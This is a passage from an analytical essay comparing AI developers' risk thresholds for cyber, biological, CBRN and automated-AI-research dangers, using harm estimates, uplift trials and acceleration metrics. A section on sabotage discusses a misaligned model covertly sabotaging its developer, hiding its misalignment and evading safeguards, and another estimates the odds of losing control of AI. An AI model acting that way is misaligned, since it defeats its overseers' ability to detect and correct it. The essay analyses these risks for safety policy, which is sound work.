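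These adjustments can only shrink the added harm, so they cannot show a net benefit. But defensive AI might also reduce the $500 billion of crime that already happens, and a 14 percent cut would outweigh the whole $67.9 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues think the net effect of AI on cybercrime could be positive, but warn that large companies and rich countries may get most of the protection. Hospitals, small firms and poorer countries could end up worse off even if total losses fell. A developer cannot say how strict its cyber threshold is without estimating these defensive benefits, though whether they justify a later trigger is a separate question.

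The baseline has a smaller problem of the same kind. A fifth of it is spending on prevention, which Anterola and colleagues spread across the ten rows as though successful attacks caused it. If firms spent more on defenses in response to AI and losses fell by the same amount, the baseline would not change.

### A yearly total or a single disaster

Almost none of the $67.9 billion would come from single incidents large enough to meet SB 53's definition. A typical successful attack costs more than $1 billion in only two of the ten rows, critical infrastructure and national-scale attacks. Together, these two rows add about $10 million a year. On the same assumptions, a model like Mythos Preview would cause one extra successful attack of this size roughly every 380 years.

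A company's choice between the two measures therefore changes its estimate of added harm by a factor of about 7,000. A limit of $1 billion a year on all cyber harm would rule out public access to this model, but the estimated harm from billion-dollar incidents alone would fall far below that limit. That lower estimate depends on success rates of 0.1 and 0.2 percent, which Anterola and colleagues kept low because they assumed the model would not help states much.

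A company that watched only for single disasters would miss a 20 percent rise in ordinary cybercrime, which would do as much damage as a $100 billion attack on the power grid. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a report from GovAI, estimates that such an attack would have to black out around 100 million people for about a week, some 10,000 times the disruption of any cyberattack on a grid so far. With a yearly measure, crime may already exceed the limit. One respondent to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, argued that attacks involving AI already cost far more than the $20 billion a year that the survey counted as catastrophic.

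Companies may have to consider the yearly total. The European Union's code of practice lists "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" as a risk that developers must assess, and Lukosiute and colleagues think that description could include many smaller attacks.

A company that cared mainly about single disasters would also need a different test. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, also from GovAI, examines worms that destroy data, like WannaCry. It identifies the main obstacle as finding flaws in widely used software that let a worm spread and take control of each machine without anyone clicking on anything. A model already has access to the network when it starts The Last Ones, so completing it is weak evidence that the model can find such flaws.

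### Building the estimate from the bottom up

Anterola and colleagues start from a worldwide total and divide it up, while *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* builds up an estimate from a single scenario. In its ransomware example, ten gangs each make 200 attacks a year, 6.4 percent succeed, and each success does $800,000 of damage, for a total of about $102 million a year.

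An estimate this specific is easier to check. At an average ransom of $165,000 per successful attack, each ten-person gang would take in $2.1 million, or perhaps $150,000 per member after costs. That is plausible compared with the salary of a Russian cybersecurity professional, about $30,000, but low for a successful criminal. US prosecutors, for example, accused one LockBit gang member of extorting $1.9 million over three years.

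The same figures cast doubt on the top-down estimate. The firm Chainalysis counted $813 million in ransom payments worldwide in 2024. At $165,000 per payment, that would be about 5,000 successful attacks, which would do $4 billion of damage at $800,000 per attack. Anterola and colleagues' baseline has 125,000 successful ransomware attacks a year and $155 billion of damage, nearly 40 times as much. Unreported payments and larger victims could explain part of the gap.

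*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which each link has a probability. Its phishing case study has separate factors for how convincing the messages are, how well they target individuals, how much of the work is automated, how many messages criminals send and what countermeasures exist, whereas Anterola and colleagues have one row for phishing. An analyst can then model how one factor affects another, such as better messages attracting more criminals, and update the whole estimate when new evidence arrives on any part of it. Anterola and colleagues also want a later version of their model to show how one kind of attack leads to another, such as stolen passwords enabling a ransomware attack.

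The network needs many more probabilities than a ten-row table, and experts would have to guess many of them at first. Lukosiute and colleagues suggest some evidence that could replace these guesses: traces of AI-written code in malware, discussion of AI tools on criminal forums, and changes in the workforce of fraud operations. The white paper does not propose a threshold.

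## Biological weapons: why the same calculation stalls

In principle, the formula behind the cyber estimate, N × P × h, works equally well for biological weapons, and Anterola and colleagues use it for both. Their cyber estimate is $67.9 billion a year, but for biology they give no total and don't assign a value to any of the three terms.

A wrong guess about biological weapons could go unnoticed for decades. Many of the cyber inputs were also guesses, but outsiders could check some of them. A count of ransom payments, for instance, suggested that the ransomware baseline was far too high.

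### No record to check against

Successful, sophisticated biological attacks are almost unknown in modern times. Analysts therefore have no useful count of attempts and no observed success rate for whole attacks, and they can only guess at the number of casualties. They can ask experts how likely a hypothetical attacker is to succeed, but they can't check the answers against outcomes.

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, cite a database of 89 cruder biological plots by non-state groups that apparently meant to release an agent. The plotters used the agent in 23 of them, and none of the 89 caused 100 or more casualties. By a standard statistical rule, zero out of 89 is compatible with any true rate from zero to about 3 percent. That range is too wide to set a threshold with, and using it means assuming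 that future plotters will resemble past ones.

There is little public evidence about attempts that involve AI. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026. In each, scientists used its Claude model for worrying biological research. These cases are weak evidence about N, because a worrying project isn't necessarily an attempted attack and Anthropic sees only its own users. The users were also scientists, whereas the most common biological threshold concerns novices.

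Without a record, analysts rely on forecasts. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people who have predicted accurately in the past) for the chance that humans would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The outbreak had to kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3 percent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range.

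If such an outbreak killed 100,000 people, the median forecast would imply 300 expected deaths a year, and the middle half of forecasts would range from 5 to 1,000. The $1 billion reference in the cyber calculation is equivalent to about 70 deaths. These forecasters therefore disagree about whether the total risk, with or without AI, is smaller or much larger than the added risk a developer with that tolerance would accept from one model.

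### The weakest stage

A biological attack has several stages, six in the model Anterola and colleagues use, and the attacker must succeed at all of them. Some stages depend mostly on information, while others depend on materials, equipment or practical skill. To get P, the analyst multiplies the chances of success at each stage, given success at the earlier ones. The analyst has to estimate these chances separately for each type of attacker, because a team that can manage one difficult stage is more likely to manage the next.

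In an abstract example with three stages, the chances are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1:

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005

If a model's advice made success at the first stage certain, the product would rise to 0.01, and further help with that stage could not raise it higher. If the model raised one of the weak stages from 0.1 to 0.5, the product would rise to 0.025, five times the original value. A model with expert-level knowledge might therefore add little to the danger, because it could be improving the stage that was already easiest.

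However, this reassurance is about proportions. Doubling a small chance of a successful attack still doubles the expected harm, and if an attack would be bad enough, that increase could exceed any reasonable tolerance.

The reassurance is also weaker when an attacker has several ways to complete a stage. If there are three independent routes, each with a 0.1 chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9³, or 0.27. With three such routes at each of the two weak stages, the product in the example rises from 0.005 to 0.037, even without help from AI. An analyst who considered only one route per stage would underestimate the risk sevenfold. Anterola and colleagues think that two of their six stages have substitutable routes, but they say experts disagree about how many there are. The number may also depend on the attacker, since a lone novice may have the time and money to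 try only one.

The weak stages may not stay weak, either, because better design software and automated laboratories could turn some practical obstacles into problems that an AI model can solve. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people usually acquire only by doing the work. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that lacking it was never as strong a barrier as many people assume, and that biosecurity professionals risk relying on this barrier too much. If tacit knowledge matters less than the stage model assumes, information matters more, and a threshold based on the stage model would trigger too late.

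### What the uplift trials have found

Researchers can't run an attack to see whether AI helps. Bengio and colleagues point out that even studying one could violate national security laws or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. Researchers therefore ask people to write plans, answer questions or do harmless laboratory work, with and without AI.

In an early example, a 2024 RAND study assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a chatbot. According to Gupta and colleagues, it found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. The chatbots dated from the summer of 2023, so the result is mostly of historical interest.

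Models have since become much better at answering questions. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). On one virology test where experts score about 22 percent, GPT-5.5 scored about 52 percent. AI also helps novices a lot, as long as the work stays on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 people with little background in biology were given questions and computer-based tasks. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without, according to Gupta and colleagues' summary.

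The laboratory results are quite different. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked through harmless tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. Half had only the internet, while the rest also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

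Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). When Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The people with AI also tended to get further before they failed.

That interval is consistent with AI hindering people, making no difference or more than doubling their success. Because so few people finished, the trial was too small to answer the question, with only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 870 participants for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in completion from 5 to 10 percent.

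*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) also changes how to interpret the low completion rate. It reanalysed the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one task. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, and only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that most lacked practical skill. But according to the notebooks, only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method, so the success rate at the practical step could be as high as 41 percent, instead of 21 percent.

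Many of these failures came from wrong advice, which better models can fix. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes. An analyst who estimated the stages from the original result would have misplaced the obstacle and expected it to last too long.

In smaller trials, Anthropic scored laboratory protocols written by experts. The experts scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic had decided beforehand to treat a ratio of 2 as a warning signal. It judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues note that the samples were small and the figures have no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall could be chance. Gupta and colleagues list a ratio of 2.53 for Opus 4, which appears to come from a different trial with eight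 to ten people per group, so whether Opus 4 reached the warning level depended on the trial.

The newest trial, from November 2026, is smaller still. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which 20 novices had five hours to write a plan for making a dangerous virus, with help from either a new model called Beam or the downloadable model Kimi K3. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but 17 of the 20 people scored zero, and the difference was not statistically significant. The trial also compared the two models only with each other, so it does not measure how much either one adds to the internet alone.

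Three people earned all the points in this trial, which shows how an average can mislead. If a model makes a few unusually capable novices dangerous and does nothing for the rest, the average may barely change, even though the added risk comes from those few.

Each of these ratios measures something different. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from such different kinds of study. It recommends measuring planning, troubleshooting and physical work separately for each type of user. Even an exact ratio wouldn't give an amount of harm by itself.

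Parry and colleagues tried to bridge this gap by asking their forecasters to imagine a repeat of the large laboratory trial. If 25 percent of the AI group succeeded and 5 percent of the internet group did, the median forecast of a major outbreak would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. At 100,000 deaths per outbreak, that adds 400 expected deaths a year, nearly six times the 70 deaths equivalent to $1 billion. A developer with a $1 billion tolerance would therefore be acting very late if it waited for a fivefold uplift in the laboratory.

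However, before the forecasters knew the results of the real trial, their median forecast was that 27 percent of the AI group would finish, about five times the true figure. The virologists' median was 40 percent and the superforecasters' was 16 percent. The groups were small, so this difference may be due to chance, but it matters because a risk model for biology would rely heavily on people like the virologists.

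### Triggers without a harm estimate

Since nobody can derive a biological threshold from a risk tolerance, the industry has looked for other ways to set one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) on biosafety found that the Forum's members use variations of the same threshold. A model reaches it if the model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources.

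The brief does not define "significantly" or settle which baseline to use. It advises developers to combine several kinds of evidence because a single test is unlikely to be conclusive. It also says that better information alone may not be enough to make a weapon, so crossing the threshold should mainly lead to further assessment or stronger safeguards. This is sensible advice for one developer, but two developers could follow it and stop at very different levels of risk.

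Anthropic has had trouble applying such wording to its own models. When it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, its threshold for novel weapons covered models that "significantly help" attackers such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic conceded that many existing models already met this threshold if it was read literally. The company said this reading didn't match the risk it was concerned about and that it would probably revise the text. The current policy refers instead to models that can substitute for scarce experts, which is harder to meet by accident.

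Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked on the study at Amazon, use numbers instead of adjectives. They recruited 527 people with a little relevant education and had them write attack plans in one of the four CBRN domains. Some used only the internet, some used an unreleased model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with its help. Sixty-seven experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

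Under the main criterion, a model provides material uplift if it improves at least one grade by 10 percent of the scale or more and the improvement is statistically significant. This must hold for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met the criterion, and the results for biology were the least concerning. The developers then added safeguards, and in a repeat test the model no longer exceeded the limits.

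The design is an improvement because it specifies the attacker, the baseline and the size of the effect in advance. But the experts only judged plans on paper, and using the same procedure in every domain does not make the thresholds equally strict. Another criterion requires AI-assisted plans to be about as reliable as real plots have been. The table shows the limits that follow from past plots and the experts' average ratings of the AI-assisted plans.

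| | Chemical | Biological | Radiological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for the chance of delivering the weapon | 55% | 26% | 7% |
| Experts' rating | 11% | 7% | 23% |
| Limit for the chance of mass casualties | 3% | 4% | 2% |
| Experts' rating | 11% | 2.6% | 21% |

The radiological plans exceeded their limit for delivery with a rating of 23 percent, which would not have exceeded the chemical or biological limit. The criterion is strictest where past attackers succeeded least often, regardless of how many attempts they made or how much harm a success would do. The radiological limit for delivery is also based on three successes in 42 plots.

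The 10 percent rule has a similar flaw. For grades that are themselves probabilities, it means ten percentage points, so a model that raised a novice's chance of causing mass casualties by nine points would not count as providing material uplift. The framework counts any attack with at least 100 casualties, so the same nine points could mean nine more expected casualties per attempt or many thousands.

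### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

Most of the public work on CBRN thresholds is about biology. Gupta and colleagues list ten earlier studies with human participants or expert graders, nine of which dealt only or mainly with biology. Anterola and colleagues don't model the other three domains, and Bengio and colleagues say that chemical risks have received less attention in testing than biological ones.

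This is odd, because chemistry has the best historical record of the four. The database that Gupta and colleagues use contains 387 chemical plots, of which 214 led to the use of an agent and 11 caused 100 or more casualties. An analyst could use these figures as a rough baseline for P and estimate N from the dates of the plots. As in cyber, the result would still depend on guesses about what AI adds, but it could be checked against later events. Chemical weapons may therefore be a better candidate than biological ones for the next threshold based on expected harm.

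Nuclear weapons need a different calculation. The nuclear task in the same study was to obtain and smuggle material, and the study gave no casualty estimate for it. The limit of 17 percent came from 23 known thefts or illicit transfers of high-threat material. Authorities recovered the material in 19 of these cases. The four apparent successes are a weak basis for a threshold, and some thefts may never have been discovered. Even a good estimate of smuggling success would leave out the buyer's chance of building a weapon and the number of people it would kill.

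### What a shared tolerance can still do

A developer can work backward from a tolerance to find which of the missing numbers matter most. Suppose it accepts 70 expected deaths a year from a model, the equivalent of $1 billion, and assumes ten attempts a year. The table shows how much the model could raise the chance of success per attempt before the risk exceeded the tolerance.

| Deaths per successful attack | Extra successes allowed | Rise in the chance of success per attempt |
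|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 in 10 years | 7 percentage points |
| 100,000 | 1 in about 1,400 years | 0.007 percentage points |

A ten-point limit like the one Gupta and colleagues use is roughly right for this tolerance if a successful attack kills 100 people, but about 1,400 times too lenient if it kills 100,000. Disagreement about the severity of an attack can change the threshold a thousandfold, while the trials are meant to distinguish an uplift of 1.4 from one of 2. A developer should first decide which attacks the threshold is meant to cover, then ask how many people might attempt them, and only then ask how much a model helps at the hardest stages.

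The companies and lawmakers have not settled even how severe the harm must be. California's SB 53 starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Anterola and colleagues consider mass-casualty scenarios, and they accept that a threshold designed for those would miss smaller attacks that the law already covers.

They do describe the trigger they would like. Experts would estimate a range for the uplift at each stage, and a computer would combine these estimates in many simulations. The trigger would apply if at least a tenth of the simulations showed the overall chance of success doubling, mainly because of gains at the stages that currently hold attackers back. High scores on knowledge tests wouldn't be enough, since models already have them.

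Nobody can apply this trigger yet. No single existing test covers the whole process, leaves room for better models to score higher, and has the backing of several independent organizations. The expert estimates for the hardest stages haven't been published either. A consortium led by the research organization FAR.AI is working on the problem for the EU, with SaferAI in charge of the risk modeling. Even with the expert estimates, the trigger would be a ratio, so someone would still have to estimate the number of attempts and deaths to compare its strictness with that of a cyber threshold.

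## Autonomy and automated AI research: a threshold without a harm estimate

Attempts, successes and deaths are the right things to count for biological weapons, even though analysts lack the numbers. These categories don't fit automated AI research. The closest equivalent to an attempt is routine work at an AI company, and a success is the better model the company is trying to build.

The harm from automated AI research would come later, through other dangers. Anterola and colleagues think defenders may not keep up with what new models let attackers do, and new models may become harder to understand and therefore to control. They measure the speed of AI progress instead of modeling the harm, which is infeasible because nothing like this has happened before.

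### One extra year of progress

At five times the 2024 pace for "several months," OpenAI's Critical level looks far more lenient than Anthropic's doubling, which is measured over a year. Anterola and colleagues compare them by how far each would put a company ahead of the normal trend:

extra progress = (pace − 1) × duration in years

- OpenAI, if "several months" means three: (5 − 1) × 0.25 = 1 year
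- Anthropic: (2 − 1) × 1 = 1 year

If "several months" means six, OpenAI's figure rises to two years. The comparison also assumes that both companies are using the same normal pace as a baseline. Even if the totals match, a company that gains its extra year in three months leaves everyone else much less time to react.

As a shared minimum, Anterola and colleagues propose a pace of progress at least five times the trend for at least three months. They chose it because it takes more advanced AI to reach than Anthropic's threshold, so a company that accepts Anthropic's wording should accept this one too. Google DeepMind's threshold, a substantial acceleration, is vague enough to be compatible with it. The rule is lenient, because a company that sustained four times the trend would make three extra years of progress every year without triggering it.

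### What a doubling requires

Anthropic specifies that its threshold refers to the pace of AI progress, not the productivity of its researchers, and the difference is large. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which makes ninefold progress overall. Twice that pace means 81-fold progress in a year. If computing power still only triples, algorithmic efficiency must improve 27-fold, which would normally take three years.

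Researchers would have to speed up by even more than that, because they need computing power to test their ideas as well as time to think of them (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In Cotra's simple model, the two inputs matter equally, so tripling output with the same computing power takes nine times the labor. She estimates that doubling AI progress requires a four- to ninefold increase in labor at first, and perhaps tenfold now that researchers have used up some of the easier ideas. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

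The same assumptions put the companies' thresholds on one rough scale. The first row is for the case where a capable assistant doubles what each researcher gets done.

| Threshold | Pace of AI progress | Pace of algorithmic progress | Increase in research labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| Anthropic | 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| OpenAI, Critical, and the proposed shared rule | 5 times | 9 times | 81 times |

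The last figure is extrapolated well beyond what the model can support, but it suggests that the gap between twice and five times the normal pace is much wider than it sounds.

### The revision of July 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic's threshold required double the rate of progress that the company would expect without significant help from AI. Under version 3.4 of the policy, from July, meeting the threshold also requires double the fastest rate that Anthropic observed, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed significantly to the research.

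The second baseline makes sense because reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, have improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models, according to the research group Epoch AI. Compared with a baseline from before reasoning models, the pace of progress could therefore double even if AI had done none of the research. Anthropic still has to judge when AI's contribution became significant, and choosing a later date could include faster years in the baseline.

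The revision also excludes a case that the April wording seemed to include. Suppose progress on some index of ability would have slowed from 16 points a year to 8, but AI tools kept it at 16. AI has doubled the pace compared with what would have happened otherwise, yet progress is no faster than before. Anthropic says this wouldn't cross the threshold, which it intends to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. That aim is reasonable, but a threshold for runaway acceleration doesn't measure how much progress AI adds. In this example, defenders would face models sooner than they would have without AI, even though the threshold hadn't been crossed.

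Anthropic also tightened the condition about the future. In April, it was enough that continuing the trend could bring even greater acceleration, but now this must seem likely. Both changes make the threshold harder to reach, but four months later Anthropic announced that it had reached it.

Anthropic's alternative test is whether its models could replace its research staff at competitive cost, which doesn't require measuring the pace of progress. But according to Zinner, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to passing this test. The pace of AI progress can apparently double while models are still well short of replacing the staff.

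### Applying the proposed rule

Anterola and colleagues apply their rule using the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI built it by combining many benchmarks, because a single benchmark usually becomes too easy within one to three years. An analyst takes the score of a company's best model, subtracts the score of its best model from at least three months earlier, and converts the difference into points per year. The rule triggers if that pace is at least five times the company's baseline.

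For Claude Mythos Preview, the earlier model is Claude Opus 4.5. On Anthropic's own version of the index, they scored 161 and 145, and Anthropic announced them 134 days apart:

(161 − 145) ÷ 134 × 365 = 43.6 points a year

The baseline is 16.4 points a year, measured from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The ratio is 2.7, so Mythos Preview doesn't trigger the rule. It would have needed a score of about 175 to do so.

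The table takes its baseline from the two 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Epoch AI scored at 130.0 and 134.3, and assumes that Epoch has not rescaled the index since. Among later models, Epoch scored Claude Opus 4.6 at 155.6 and Claude Fable 5, released 124 days later, at 161.0. In Epoch's November 11 newsletter, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. Anthropic uses a different selection of benchmarks, so its scores should not be mixed with Epoch's.

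| Model | Index | Gain over earlier model | Points a year | Baseline | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Anthropic's | 16 points in 134 days | 43.6 | 16.4 | 2.7 |
| Fable 5 (June 2026) | Epoch's | 5.4 points in 124 days | 16.0 | 12.6 | 1.3 |
| Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | Epoch's | 13 points in 153 days | 31.0 | 12.6 | 2.5 |

None of the three ratios is close to 5, but they are unreliable because the baseline is so uncertain. Epoch's interval for the later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs from 129.9 to 138.7, so the baseline could be anything from zero to about 26 points a year. A usable rule would need a baseline fitted to many models. The baseline would also have to stay fixed, as Anterola and colleagues point out, because one that rose with each acceleration might never show a break in the trend.

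METR had much better data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because its staff spent eleven weeks at the company and saw results for unreleased models. They estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

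Even the top of METR's interval is far below five. But a year at 1.9 times the normal pace adds 0.9 years of progress, nearly the year that Anterola and colleagues used to equate the two companies' thresholds. Their rule doesn't count this gain because it came too slowly. A limit on the total progress gained, as well as on speed, would fix this.

### A late alarm

A model's score reflects research that people and earlier models did before it existed. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their rule therefore detects acceleration only after it has happened, and that the new model will probably speed up research further. By the time a company has kept up five times the normal pace for three months, it has made 15 months of normal progress. They call the rule conservative in the sense that every company should be willing to accept it, but it is not conservative for anyone who wants an early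 warning.

Outsiders would find out later still, because they see only released models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that recent internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. A company could also delay a release to stay below the threshold, so Anterola and colleagues suggest auditors may have to measure models inside the companies.

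The tests are also becoming less conclusive. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its earlier threshold for AI research was becoming harder to rule out, and that doing so took more subjective judgment than the company would like. METR researchers reported in November that the relevant abilities were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

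Anthropic's threshold avoids some of the delay because it counts a doubling the company expects. According to Zinner, Anthropic warned investors in October that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward, and a week later it added that this had already happened. A threshold based on expectations can trigger in time, but outsiders have to trust the forecast. Anthropic hasn't published which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

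The evidence from the summer was no easier to interpret. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that figures in the private version of Anthropic's report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, against a threshold of 2; no available measurement is precise enough to detect that difference. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward "not crossed."

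### Sabotage by a misaligned model

A model that sabotages its developer's work is a separate danger with its own threshold, and this danger fits the formula somewhat better. N would be the number of opportunities for sabotage, which depends on the model's access. P would be the chance that the model tries, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds unnoticed. A capability benchmark helps estimate only the chance that it succeeds unnoticed.

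Anthropic's August risk report describes the likelihood of these factors in words rather than numbers. Anthropic considers strong covert abilities "unlikely" and unknown pervasive misalignment "very unlikely." If such misalignment did exist, it judges that the safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

If a reader takes these phrases to mean a 5 percent chance of covert ability, a 1 percent chance of misalignment and a 30 percent chance that the safeguards fail, the product is about 1 in 6,700. Another reader might take the same phrases to mean 20, 5 and 45 percent, which gives about 1 in 220, thirty times the risk. Multiplying also assumes that the factors are unrelated, but a model with strong covert abilities would be better at hiding its misalignment and evading the safeguards.

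Anthropic raised its overall rating for this risk from "very low" to "low" in its August report (rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Because the ratings have no numbers attached, the risk could have doubled or increased a hundredfold.

METR's reviewers also thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." An argument based on limited ability gets weaker as models improve, and faster research makes them improve sooner.

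### Exchanging years for deaths

To compare an AI research threshold with a cyber or biological one, an analyst would need to know how many deaths an extra year of AI progress is equivalent to. One way to estimate this is to add up the harm from whatever would arrive a year early. If faster research brought a model like Mythos Preview to the public a year sooner without also speeding up defenses, the cost would be the cyber estimate's $67.9 billion, equivalent to about 4,800 deaths at the US Department of Transportation's dollar value per death.

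But AI research also speeds up defenses and medicine. A single drug that prevents 10,000 deaths a year would outweigh the whole harm if it arrived a year early. On this accounting, acceleration might save lives on balance, and there would be no reason to have a threshold.

The companies mainly fear a much worse outcome, in which people lose control of AI altogether. If an extra year of progress raised the chance of human extinction by one in a million, the expected death toll would be 8,000, counting only people alive today. If it raised the chance by one in a thousand, the toll would be 8 million. A tolerance of 70 deaths a year would allow a rise of about one in 114 million. An analyst could not determine from any evidence which of these figures is closest to the truth.

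The exchange rate would also change over time. A year of progress starting from the chatbots of 2022 carries a different danger than a year of progress starting from systems that can already do most AI research. Any fixed rate would therefore mostly reflect its author's assumptions about loss of control. A developer can defend a limit on acceleration as a way to give society time to adapt, but can't show that the limit is as strict as its cyber threshold.

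### A probability for loss of control

Some people have tried to estimate the missing probability. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided the danger into six steps, including people building capable AI agents and those agents seeking power in ways nobody intended. He multiplied his estimates for the steps and got about a 5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2070, which he later raised to more than 10 percent.

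This method makes it easy to see where two people disagree, but small errors compound. Someone who set each of the six estimates 10% too low would get just over half the correct answer. We also have no record of past cases to check the result against, and a near miss is hard to recognize when nobody knows how close it came.

Forecasting tournaments collect many people's judgments instead. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. The two groups spent months exchanging arguments, but their estimates barely moved closer together.

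Even the lower forecast is enormous by the standards of the other domains. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, it comes to about 390,000 expected deaths a year, more than 5,000 times a tolerance of 70. The forecast covers the whole industry over many decades, so no single model accounts for all of it. Still, a developer that took it seriously and applied the same tolerance in every domain could hardly justify building more capable models, and if the developer dismissed the forecast, it would have no other estimate to use.

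Amodei objects to treating AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully companies train their models, how well they can see what a model is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. This is a good objection to giving a single probability for all of AI, but a weaker one to estimating the risk from a particular model with particular safeguards. Insurers estimate the chance of a burglary even though it depends on the locks, but they have records of many burglaries to work from.

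## Test sensitivity and safety buffers as hidden sources of unequal strictness

Two thresholds set at the same expected harm are equally strict only if developers notice equally soon when a model crosses them. Developers rely mostly on tests to find out, and some tests miss much more than others. A company with a good cyber test and a poor biological one would allow more biological harm than it intended, even if it had set both thresholds correctly.

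### How a late test changes a threshold

Suppose a cyber threshold and a biological threshold each stand for $1 billion of added harm a year, and the harm that new models could do doubles every four months. The cyber test detects a crossing two months late and the biological test eight months late. By then, the harm has grown:

harm at detection = threshold × 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

- Cyber: $1 billion × 2^(2/4) = $1.4 billion
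- Biological: $1 billion × 2^(8/4) = $4 billion

The biological threshold is nearly three times as lenient as the cyber one, although the company's safety framework would show them as equal.

A safety buffer corrects this by setting off the alarm before a model reaches the threshold. To act at $1 billion of harm in both domains, the company would set the cyber alarm at the level of ability that corresponds to about $710 million, and the biological alarm at the level that corresponds to $250 million. The table shows the harm at which the company would act with different buffers.

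| | Cyber | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| No buffer | $1.4 billion | $4 billion |
| Two-month buffer in both domains | $1 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Buffer matched to each test's delay | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Matched buffers, but harm now doubles every two months | $1.4 billion | $4 billion |

Giving the biological and cyber thresholds the same buffer makes both stricter but leaves the biological one just as lenient relative to the cyber one. Matched buffers work until progress speeds up, when the original inequality fully returns.

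The last row assumes the delays stay the same in months. This is realistic if they come from slow procedures, such as an eight-week laboratory trial with novices. If a test is late because it detects only very strong abilities, faster progress also shortens the delay, and the old buffer still works. As progress accelerates, biological tests that involve people in a laboratory are therefore more likely than automated cyber tests to need larger buffers.

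An unpredictable delay also requires a larger buffer. If the biological test were equally likely to detect a crossing immediately or 16 months late, the average delay would still be eight months. But the harm at detection would be either $1 billion or $16 billion, which averages $8.5 billion instead of $4 billion.

### Why tests miss abilities

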